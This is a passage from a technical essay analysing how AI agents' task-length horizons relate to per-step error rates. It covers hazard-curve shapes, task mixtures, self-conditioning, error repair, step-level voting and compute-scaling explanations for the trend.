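| Shape | Halving the hazard multiplies horizons by | Fall in hazard needed to double horizons | Doubling time if the hazard halves every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 6.5 | 1.3-fold | 2.6 months |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.5-fold | 4.2 months |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.9-fold | 6.3 months |
| 1 (constant) | 2 | 2-fold | 7 months |
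| 2 | 1.4 | 4-fold | 14 months |

Ord mistakenly treated stretching the success curve and lowering the hazard as the same operation. If the curve is stretched to twice its length, the agent is as likely to finish a two-hour task as it previously was to finish a one-hour task. This halves the hazard but also delays it, so the hazard previously faced at minute 30 is halved and moved to minute 60. The delay makes no difference if the hazard is constant, but if the hazard falls during the task, the delay moves higher hazards into later minutes and undoes part of the reduction. With a shape parameter of 0.6, stretching the curve twofold lowers the hazard at each minute by a factor of only 1.5.

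Lowering a Weibull hazard multiplies the horizons at all thresholds by the same factor, although that factor isn't *c*. With METR's logistic curve, the factor depends on the threshold. If the 50% horizon is 60 minutes and the slope *β* is 1, halving the hazard at every minute raises the 50% horizon to 180 minutes, a factor of 3. The 80% horizon rises from 15 minutes to 34, a factor of 2.25, and the 99% horizon almost exactly doubles. So if agents improved by a uniform cut in this hazard, the 50% horizon would grow faster than the 80% horizon. METR's original data show the two growing together, which is evidence for stretching. Increasing the Weibull scale *λ* also stretches the curve.

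The derivation's main conclusion still holds with the new curve, since an exponential fall in the hazard still produces exponential growth in horizons, but the growth rate is different. If the shape κ stays fixed and the hazard halves every *D* months, horizons double every κ × *D* months. At a shape of 0.6, METR's seven-month doubling requires the hazard to halve only every 11.7 months. The 3,300-fold growth in horizons from GPT-2 to o3 would require a 3,300-fold fall in a constant hazard, but only about a 130-fold fall at a shape of 0.6. An explanation of why errors fall therefore has to account for a much smaller fall if the hazard declines during a task.

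The derivation requires a fixed shape. If the shape changed from one generation of models to the next, the growth factor would change too, and a steady decline in the hazard would no longer produce a straight line on METR's logarithmic axis. Ord reads Hamilton's fits as showing that the shape has hardly changed, which is reassuring, though he warns that the data for any individual model are noisy.

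### What happens at 99%

Different curves that agree at 50% can give very different horizons at high success thresholds. For METR's logistic curve, the horizon at success probability *p* is

T = T50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 99% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 99^(1/β). For leading models, the slope β in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* ranges from about 1.1 for GPT-5 in METR's older data to about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 in the newer data. Every agent in the table has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. The last column shows how long the 99% horizon would take to reach 60 minutes if horizons double every seven months and the curve keeps its shape.

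| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Delay from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 3.6 years |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 17 minutes | 33 seconds | 4.0 years |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 5.9 years |
| Logistic, slope 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 3.9 years |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 6 minutes | 2 seconds | 6.4 years |

Ord reports that the Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic fit's, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". That gap depends on the slopes. If a Weibull curve and a logistic curve both have a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, their 99% horizons are 20 seconds and 36 seconds, less than a factor of two apart. For a twentyfold gap, the two fits would already have to differ at 80%. Ord is still right that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, because the slope is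 so hard to estimate.

Barry's note for METR explains that the logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted slope shallower. Barry recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

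In the newer data, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* estimates 50% horizons of 188 minutes for o3 and 664 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. With the slopes from the same fits, the formula gives 99% horizons of about 70 seconds for o3 and 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. Taken literally, this means Claude Opus 4.6 can handle tasks 3.5 times as long as o3 can at 50% reliability, but less than a third as long at 99%. More likely, a few odd failures on easy tasks have flattened the curve for Claude Opus 4.6. With a single slope for all models, which predicted best in Barry's test, the 99% horizon would also have grown 3.5-fold.

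These horizons also fall among METR's very short Software Atomic Actions, and Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates between these and the longer tasks. A 99% horizon of three seconds therefore reflects how often an agent gets a trivial question wrong. The derivation needs the rate at which the agent fails small steps inside a long programming task, and the horizon gives little idea of that rate.

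In the subtitle of his October 2026 preprint, *Three hazards under one horizon*, Pranay Mahendrakar states that the trend at 50% "barely depends on which is right", but that every high-reliability forecast does. The arithmetic above supports this for forecasts of the horizon's level. A forecast of the 99% horizon's growth rate depends less on this choice, since any curve that keeps its shape grows at the same rate at every threshold.

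### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

METR's success curve compares separate tasks of different lengths, and no agent is observed ten minutes into a ten-hour task. Ord and Hamilton read a shape parameter below 1 as a hazard that declines as a task goes on, but the curve could look the same if the hazard were constant within each task and some tasks were harder per minute than others.

For example, suppose that at every length, half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The hazard stays constant during each task.

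| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 30 minutes | 92% | 25% | 58% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |

Average success drops by 27% over the first 15 minutes of task length, by 20% over the next 15, and by only 4% over the 15 minutes after the four-hour mark. The decline slows because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks once they are long, so the remaining successes come from easy tasks with a low hazard. A reader who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

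Ord warns in a footnote to the paper version of his half-life essay that averaging over easy and hard tasks would make the hazard appear to decline, even if every task had a constant hazard. He doesn't return to the point in his retraction.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a November 2026 preprint by Ruiqi Zhao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, makes it exact. Any logistic success curve of METR's form with a slope of 1 or less is identical to the average of some collection of constant-hazard tasks. At a slope of 1, this takes one line of calculus. Let the hazard rate *r* vary from task to task with an exponential distribution whose mean is 1/T50 per minute. The average success at length *t* is then

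∫ e^(−rt) × T50 × e^(−r × T50) dr = 1 / (1 + t/T50)

where the integral runs over all values of *r* from zero up. The right-hand side is METR's curve with *β* equal to 1. It has an 80% horizon of exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is the ratio Ord found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and put down to noise. So that result is no reason to reject a constant hazard within tasks. It counts only against the assumption that all tasks share the same one.

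Zhao shows more generally that if the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve with shape *k*, and tasks differ in difficulty by a random multiplier, then a fitted shape of 0.6 across tasks is compatible with any *k* of 0.6 or more. That includes a constant hazard (*k* = 1) and a hazard that rises during the task (*k* = 2). Mixing tasks can make the overall curve flatter than the curves for individual tasks, but never steeper. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, and the fitted shape across tasks was 0.53, lower than the value that led Ord to retract. More tasks or better timing wouldn't distinguish these possibilities, since they produce the same curve even with perfect data.

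A steep curve would be informative, because mixing can't produce one. Zhao finds logistic slopes slightly above 1 for o3 and GPT-5 in the older data and notes that, if the logistic form is correct, the hazard within tasks must rise at first. But that inference depends heavily on the logistic form. If every task had the same constant hazard, the success curve would be exponential, and a logistic curve with the same 50% and 80% horizons would still have a slope of 1.22.

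The derivation depends heavily on which explanation is right. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, the hazards differ between tasks, and a new model halves all of them. Each task then behaves like an old task of half its length, so the average curve stretches by a factor of two and every horizon doubles. This matches the simple result from the chain of steps, even though the average curve looks like a declining hazard. In general, halving every task's hazard multiplies the horizons by 2^(1/k), where *k* is the shape within tasks. The table of Weibull shapes therefore applies to *k*, and Hamilton's 0.6 is only a lower bound on *k*. On the evidence of METR's success curves alone, errors might have to fall 1.5-fold, twofold, fourfold or more to double the horizon.

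### What repeated runs can add

METR ran each task repeatedly, and comparing those runs can show something the success curve doesn't, which is whether an agent's failures are spread evenly across tasks of the same length or concentrated in some of them. If all 15-minute tasks were equally hard and an agent succeeded 73% of the time, it would succeed in both of two runs of the same task 53% of the time (0.73 squared). If it instead always solved 73% of the tasks and never solved the rest, it would succeed in both runs 73% of the time.

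Zhao turns this into a measurement of *k*. Passing a task twice means surviving its accumulated hazard twice, which is as hard as passing one task of double the length if the hazard is constant. In the mixture above, the chance of two successes on a 15-minute task is the average of 0.96² and 0.50², or 58%, which is also the chance of one success on a 30-minute task. When the hazard rises during a task, doubling the length more than doubles the accumulated hazard, so the matching task is shorter than 30 minutes. It is 21 minutes long when *k* is 2. In general, the matching task is 2^(1/k) times as long as the original, so comparing the curves for one success and two successes gives an estimate of 1/k. The hazard is rising if this value is below 1 and falling if it is above 1.

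Zhao applied this to METR's two public releases of run-by-run data, which cover the original 170 tasks and the 228 tasks of January 2026. The table counts how many leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) have a 95% confidence interval for 1/k entirely below 1. Some analyses exclude models with too little data.

| Runs and tasks included | Older data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
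| All pairs of runs, all tasks | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people were timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | too little data | 0 of 6 |

In the older data, estimates from different batches range from 0.24 to 0.43. The estimate for GPT-5 is 0.30, so two successes on a task are about as likely as one success on a task 1.23 times as long. If that reflected how GPT-5's hazard changes during a task, the hazard would have to fall about tenfold to double the horizon. In the simple derivation a twofold fall is enough, so this would be a serious problem for it. In a separate preprint that Zhao cites, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that the 50% horizon for four successes in a row is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one. With a constant hazard, it would be four times shorter.

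The newer data weaken the conclusion. With only tasks that people were timed on, none of the ten leading models has an interval entirely below 1. The effect also disappears when Zhao uses only tasks with guessed human times, which makes it less likely that the guesses alone produce the result for the full set. Across all the models with enough data, the median estimate is 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with guessed ones, so it is further below 1 for the two groups together than for either alone. Differences between the groups or errors in the human times could cause this, and Zhao hasn't identified which is responsible. Using only timed tasks also removes most of the long ones, since METR had timed people on few of them, and long tasks are the ones that strong models sometimes fail.

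A hazard that declines within tasks would produce an interval entirely above 1, and no model in any of the main analyses has one. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a decline, which is weaker than evidence that there isn't one. Still, Ord's retraction was based on a success curve that can't distinguish a declining hazard from a mixture of tasks, and the only test so far that can distinguish them doesn't support the decline.

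The test has demanding assumptions of its own. Runs of the same task must be independent. If runs launched together share a server fault, for example, they will fail together, and the hazard will seem to rise. Comparing runs from different batches removes faults confined to a single batch, but not those that persist across batches. In simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, Zhao's check for such correlation detected it at most 13% of the time. The spread of difficulty among tasks must also be the same at all lengths, and the success curve must have METR's logistic form. If long tasks vary more in difficulty than short ones, the estimate of *k* could be too high or too low.

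Interpreting *k* as a change in hazard during a task also assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Without that assumption, a value above 1 may only mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs. For example, an eight-hour task could be more than eight times as risky as a one-hour task because it requires harder ideas from the start, even if the hazard doesn't rise during the task.

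This is also a recent preprint by a single author. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote the code and drafted the text, and says he checked the proofs and results himself. The argument about mixtures rests on classical theorems from survival analysis and is easy to verify, as the integral above shows. The estimates of 1/k depend on many more choices, and nobody has replicated them yet.

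Settling the matter would take different data. Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on one task cut off at several lengths, so that the one-hour version is the first hour of the eight-hour version. Mahendrakar, by Zhao's account, recommends that evaluators publish the spread of success rates across individual tasks, not just the average. Experiments that score every step measure the hazard more directly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* used this approach and found that the hazard rose during a run, the opposite of what Ord inferred from METR's curves.

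## What one mistake does to the rest of a task

The simple derivation assumes that a mistake ends the task. In practice, an agent can often repair a mistake, but a mistake can also make later ones more likely. Experiments that score every step can show both effects.

### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that is long but not hard. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running sum and reports the result. If the first three words stand for 40, −15 and 8, the right answers are 40, 25 and 33. The model needs no outside knowledge, and it doesn't need to plan because the words arrive in order.

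The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and made them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, so by the horizon formula its average error rate must have been at least 4.5%. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains did not appear to shrink over the sizes tested.

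The first turn is a poor guide to the error rate because it is easier than the others. The sum starts at zero, so the answer is just the first word's number. In separate tests, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running sum of numbers they were shown, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Even in a task this uniform, models are much less likely to get a step wrong in isolation than inside a chain.

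### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous answer, even when that answer was wrong, so carrying forward an earlier mistake doesn't explain the decline. The growing length of the conversation might be the cause, or the model's earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely.

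To separate these causes, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's past answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They attribute this to how language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, which makes a wrong answer a natural continuation of a list of wrong answers.

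Larger models lost less accuracy as tasks got longer, but their own earlier errors hurt their accuracy no less. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of inserted errors rose.

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models had thinking switched on, so that they wrote out their reasoning before answering, as reinforcement learning had trained them to do. They were then as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. The training may have shifted them away from producing the most likely continuation and toward producing the right answer. Alternatively, each turn may have been more of a fresh start because the set-up deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these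 explanations.

Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B fails within 15 turns, though. That figure counts only runs without any mistakes, so the model has no earlier errors of its own to react to. Self-conditioning shortens a horizon only when an agent can still complete the task after its first mistake, so it matters for real tasks only because agents can correct their mistakes in them.

Self-conditioning seems to occur on agent benchmarks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, typically because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They caution that what counts as a correct step in these tasks is subjective.

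They also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The error rates in the last column are calculated from the horizon formula, assuming a constant rate.

| Model (2025 results) | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no reasoning | fewer than 4 | more than 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 | under 0.22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |
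| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |

DeepSeek-R1 is the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, so letting a model reason before it answers lengthened the chain more than 25-fold. The error rates are approximate because a model can add a list in groups instead of one number at a time. Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with products of small matrices, which are harder to compute by shortcut, and again found that models needed to reason to get beyond the first few steps.

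### When the error rate rises with length

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of the same period, including GPT-5, on problems that repeat one operation many times. Without tools, the models shifted every letter of a string one place along the alphabet, added long numbers, or multiplied strings of operators from quantum mechanics. As the problems got longer, the share of perfect answers fell faster than exponentially for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high at first, then collapsed at around 7 to 344 steps, depending on the model and task.

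Since mixing easy and hard problems can only flatten a success curve, the error rate must be higher in longer problems. Hou and colleagues describe it with the formula

P(all correct) = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

where *N* is the number of steps, β₀ is the error rate for a one-step problem, and α is the factor by which the error rate grows with each added step. When α is 1, this is the simple derivation again. Their fitted values run from 1.003 to 1.10.

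Even a small rise changes how much a falling error rate lengthens the horizon. The next table gives the 50% horizon in steps as the base error rate halves three times. The third column uses Hou and colleagues' formula with an α of 1.02. The last column uses a Weibull curve with shape 2, scaled to start at the same horizon.

| Base error rate | Constant error rate | α = 1.02 | Weibull, shape 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
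| 0.1% | 693 | 99 | 99 |
| 0.05% | 1,386 | 123 | 140 |
| 0.025% | 2,773 | 149 | 198 |
| 0.0125% | 5,545 | 175 | 280 |

With the Weibull curve, each halving of the base error rate adds 41% to the horizon, so growth is slower than with a constant error rate but still exponential. With an α of 1.02, each halving adds only about 25 steps, so an exponential fall in the base error rate produces roughly linear growth. For the horizon to double under that formula, the 2% rise per added step would also have to halve, to 1%.

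Hou and colleagues' data don't settle which curve is right. A Weibull curve, also called a stretched exponential, fitted best in 14 of the 19 cases, and their own formula in three. The curves put the point where accuracy collapses today in nearly the same place, but they differ on how far it would move if models improved. If horizons on real tasks have grown exponentially while error rates rise within tasks, then either the rise follows something like the Weibull curve or it has also become less steep in newer models.

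These curves compare separate problems of different lengths, so a 100-letter string might be harder than a shorter one from the first letter. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, instead followed individual runs of 400 steps in which Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, kept a ledger. For each record, the model had to update a counter, add two numbers, and report whether the record's code had appeared before. For each task, Serval measured the chance of an error given no earlier error of the same kind, which is the quantity the horizon formula uses.

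The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The error rate for processing the current record stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step, although Serval can't rule out a modest rise. The error rate for recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Despite that sixfold rise, the model was no more likely late in the run than early on to miss a code that had last appeared 5 or 40 steps before. Many of the late errors were misses at distances of 150 or 300 steps, which can't occur early in a run. Others were false alarms, in which the model reported a new code as a repeat, and these went from 1 before step 200 to 39 after it. A longer run gives the model more to remember and confuse. The error rate therefore depends on how much a step draws on earlier ones, which step number only approximates. It might rise little in a programming task made of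 fairly separate parts, but a lot in one where every change interacts with all the previous ones.

Newer models still do worse on longer chains in at least one demanding setting. In *ExeWorldBench*, Peng, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that build animated machines in which each stage sets off the next, such as a ball that rolls down a ramp and tips a seesaw. An AI judge scored every stage and its link to the next, and each machine's score was the average of these scores. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (the latter run in Claude Code) scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage machines as on short ones.

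A chain could lose points this way even at a constant error rate, because a machine that jams at stage three never reaches stage four. But at a constant error rate, a 13-stage machine should have at least as many working stages on average as a 4-stage one, so its average score can't fall below 4/13, or 31%, of the shorter machine's. A fall to a fifth suggests that each stage was harder to get right in a longer machine. However, these are judged scores, which don't translate into error rates. GPT-6 Astra was much steadier when run in the Codex CLI scaffold, but Peng and colleagues had used that combination to assemble the reference animations for one of the two tasks, which may have favored it.

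### What repair does to the horizon

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on a fraction *e* of steps and catches and fixes a share *c* of its mistakes. Only the rest are fatal, so the fatal error rate is e(1 − c), and the 50% horizon is

H ≈ ln 2 / (e(1 − c))

With a raw error rate of 1%, the horizons are as follows:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Fatal error rate | 50% horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
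| 0% | 1% | 69 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 138 |
| 75% | 0.25% | 277 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 693 |
| 95% | 0.05% | 1,386 |

An agent that repairs 95% of its mistakes instead of 90% has twice the horizon, even if it makes just as many, so a growing horizon doesn't by itself show that agents make fewer mistakes. If the raw error rate and the unrepaired share both halve in each generation, the horizon quadruples each generation. Halving both every 14 months would be enough to produce METR's seven-month doubling.

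Repairs take extra steps, so *H* has to count the steps a task requires, not the steps an agent takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. In an extreme case from *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a survival game, the game rejected 468 of the model mimo-v2.6-pro's proposals for building sites before it had accepted seven. About 98% of the proposals were errors, but none was fatal. Estimating *e* from that log and putting it into the simple formula would give a predicted horizon of less than one step.

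The repair formula also assumes that *c* is the same for every mistake. *ASIWorld* found that most agents eventually recover when the game reports an error, but drop details and skip final steps when nothing alerts them. The timing of a mistake can also matter. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that agents that choose one step at a time rarely recover from an early mistake, while agents that look ahead and compare whole sequences of moves recover no matter when they make their first mistake.

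Telling a model to check its work isn't a reliable way to raise *c*. Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck their running sum on every turn. Gemma3 did better at first but then ran out of room for text, and the Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved because they made new mistakes while checking.

### How often agents recover

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on recovery in realistic work. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. After that mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never noticed the mistake.

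If *c* were 30.5%, repair would lengthen the horizon by a factor of only 1.44. The true share is probably higher. A run counts as recovered only if it ends in success, so an agent that fixes its first mistake but fails on a later one counts as not recovering. The definition of a mistake also leaves out many small slips that agents correct easily, because it covers only decisions that change something, were wrong on the evidence the agent had, and led away from a solution.

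Whether agents recovered from a mistake depended on the task and the feedback from the environment, not on the scaffold. Software agents seldom noticed their mistakes but often recovered anyway, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but stayed stuck. The repair rate therefore depends partly on the task. METR's software tasks let an agent run its code, so a model with the same raw error rate could have shorter horizons in fields with less feedback.

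Other evidence suggests that successful agents rely heavily on repair. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents fixed an error in 39 to 44% of successful runs, depending on how the researchers had trained them. If every error were fatal, none of those runs would have succeeded. Training can also raise the repair rate. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) taught error recovery to a model that plans physical actions, and the model's success rate rose from 24% to 39% on tasks of up to ten subtasks and from 14% to 29% on longer ones. The relative gain was larger on the longer tasks, as expected if they offer more chances to recover. None of these results measures how *c* has changed over the generations of models in METR's trend.

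Rahman and colleagues also found that mistakes cluster. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Mistakes would also cluster if some stretches of work were harder than others, so this isn't a measurement of self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues could attribute the effect to the earlier errors because they had inserted those errors on purpose. Rahman and colleagues do report that many mistakes result from earlier ones. Invalid actions were the most common kind, but they mostly followed from an earlier fault in reasoning or planning.

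If agents can repair mistakes, clustering of mistakes changes how error rates relate to time horizons. For example, an agent might repair 90% of its mistakes, with each mistake making the next step 12 times as likely to be wrong.

| Error rate after a correct step | Horizon without clustering | Horizon with clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 138 | 70 |
| 2.5% | 277 | 208 |
| 1.25% | 554 | 486 |

At a 5% error rate, clustering halves the horizon, because one mistake often starts a run of them and the agent has to repair them all. Halving the error rate to 2.5% nearly triples the horizon, since mistakes become rarer and the runs get shorter. Halving the error rate again multiplies the horizon by 2.3, and with further halvings the factor approaches 2. So when agents can repair their mistakes, self-conditioning shortens the horizons of weak agents most and makes the horizon grow faster than the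 error rate falls. A rising error rate of the kind Hou and colleagues found has the opposite effect on growth.

### Voting at every step

An outside system can also correct errors, without any improvement in the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, made all of them without a mistake using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't do extended reasoning.

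MAKER makes a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system keeps sampling answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. It discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these tend to come from faulty reasoning. No call includes the rest of the history, so the text doesn't grow and the model has no past errors to imitate. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased.

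If the model errs at rate *e* and all its errors favor the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the vote picks the wrong move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − e)/e)^k)

For small *e* this is close to e^k. With an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly the model's rate on short answers, a single call per move gives a 50% horizon of 693 moves. A lead of two votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million, which gives only a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of three, which MAKER used, cuts it to about one in a billion and raises the chance of finishing to 99.9%.

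Voting also makes horizons grow faster as the model improves. With a lead of three, halving the model's error rate divides the error rate after voting by eight, so the horizon grows eightfold. On tasks that allow this kind of voting, the model's error rate would need to halve only every 21 months for the horizon to double every seven months.

Voting takes at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of calls for *s* steps grows as *s* × ln *s*. But this holds only if each call covers one small step. When a call covers many steps, two answers rarely match, and votes for the right one take much longer to accumulate. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that, at a 1% error rate per step, calls that cover 100 steps each use 2.7 times as much computation per step as calls that cover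 one. With 1,000 steps per call, the factor is about 23,000.

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. If a model usually makes the same mistake at some step, more votes make that mistake more likely to win. In two trial runs of 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice. In the full puzzle, however, it made repeated errors on some moves, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Voting helped only marginally when Sinha and colleagues had Gemma3 12B vote on each turn of the running sum. The votes all continued the same conversation, which probably made the errors more alike.

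The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, every step is the same size, and any two correct answers are identical. In a METR task, finding the steps is part of the work, and two correct edits to a program will seldom match character for character. Tests can do some of the checking, as they did for Rahman and colleagues' software agents. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, agents' reliability increasingly comes from the software around the model, called the scaffold, although researchers find it hard to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. METR's horizons measure the two together, so better error correction in the scaffold would lengthen them even if the model made as many mistakes as before.

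## Why error rates would fall by a constant factor

The derivation assumes that the error rate falls by a constant factor in each period. This fall has two proposed explanations, one based on the computing power used in training and one on the data that models learn from.

### From loss per token to errors per task

Language models get better at predicting text in a regular way as developers train them with more compute, meaning more calculation. The usual measure is the loss. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect prediction scores zero. Some of the loss is irreducible because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The rest, the reducible loss *L*, falls as a power law in training compute *C*:

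L = A × C^(−α)

Here *A* and *α* are constants. Multiplying compute by a given factor always divides the loss by the same amount, and the loss falls faster when the exponent *α* is larger.

Fogelson and colleagues, extending an argument that Schaeffer and colleagues made in 2023, use this law to reach an error rate. If the irreducible part is negligible, the model produces the right token with probability e^(−L). If errors on different tokens are independent, an answer of *T* tokens is entirely right with probability e^(−LT). The error rate for the whole answer is then

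ε = 1 − e^(−LT) ≈ L × T

With a reducible loss of 0.01 and an answer of 20 tokens, the error rate is 18%. Halving the loss brings it to 9.5%, and halving it again to 4.9%. The error rate is therefore roughly proportional to the loss and follows the same power law in compute. Each answer represents one step of a longer task, so by the horizon formula, the horizon grows as the error rate falls.

Time enters because compute has grown exponentially. If effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, grows by a factor *G* each year, the error rate after *t* years is

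ε(t) = ε₀ × G^(−αt)

and it halves every ln 2 / (α × ln G) years. Both ingredients are necessary, since an error rate that follows a power law in time alone doesn't make horizons grow exponentially.

Some experiments support the power law without using the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) models the negative logarithm of benchmark accuracy as A/C^α, which is the same formula as e^(−LT) but with an exponent fitted to each benchmark. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) measures the error per step of small models that reason by generating a sequence of images. On text tasks, the median error fell from 0.174 with 7.6 million parameters to 0.064 with 130 million. The fitted power law predicted the error of a 458-million-parameter model to within 2%, and a second power law, for tracing curves, was accurate to within 8%.

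Predicting task performance from the loss is harder. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites several papers that document failures of this method, and argues that the loss can stop being informative about a task while performance on the task still improves.

### The predicted speed

The compute argument also implies a rate for the exponential growth it predicts. Fogelson and colleagues note that under the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, halving the error takes roughly 90 times the training compute, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.15. The image-generating models have exponents of 0.34 and 0.36 for model size. If training data grows in step with size, compute grows as the square of size, so their exponents for compute are about 0.17 and 0.18, similar to the Chinchilla figure.

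Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. For algorithmic efficiency, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three similar estimates. In one, the compute needed halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. The other two are about threefold and fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, based on how quickly later models reach an existing level of capability with less compute. Its 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights for the different capability levels.

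With fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. It would therefore increase 90-fold every 20 months, halving the error rate and doubling the horizon each time. A doubling time of 207 days, or just under seven months, would need an exponent of about 0.45, and one of four months would need about 0.77.

| Yearly growth: compute × efficiency | Doubling time with the Chinchilla exponent | Exponent needed for 207 days | Exponent needed for 4 months |
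|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 1 (no algorithmic progress) | 34 months | 0.76 | 1.29 |
| 4.1 × 2.8 (Fogelson and colleagues) | 22 months | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 5 × 3 | 20 months | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 6 × 4 | 17 months | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 5 × 60 (MIRI's estimate of efficiency) | 9.5 months | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Even the most extreme estimate doesn't produce METR's seven-month doubling time. With the Chinchilla exponent, effective compute would have to grow about 2,800-fold a year to match it. Fogelson and colleagues don't address the mismatch. Their horizon projections to 2040 use METR's doubling time instead of one calculated from their own growth rates and the 90-fold figure. Their argument gives a reason for exponential growth, but the rate it predicts is about three times too slow.

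### What could make up the difference

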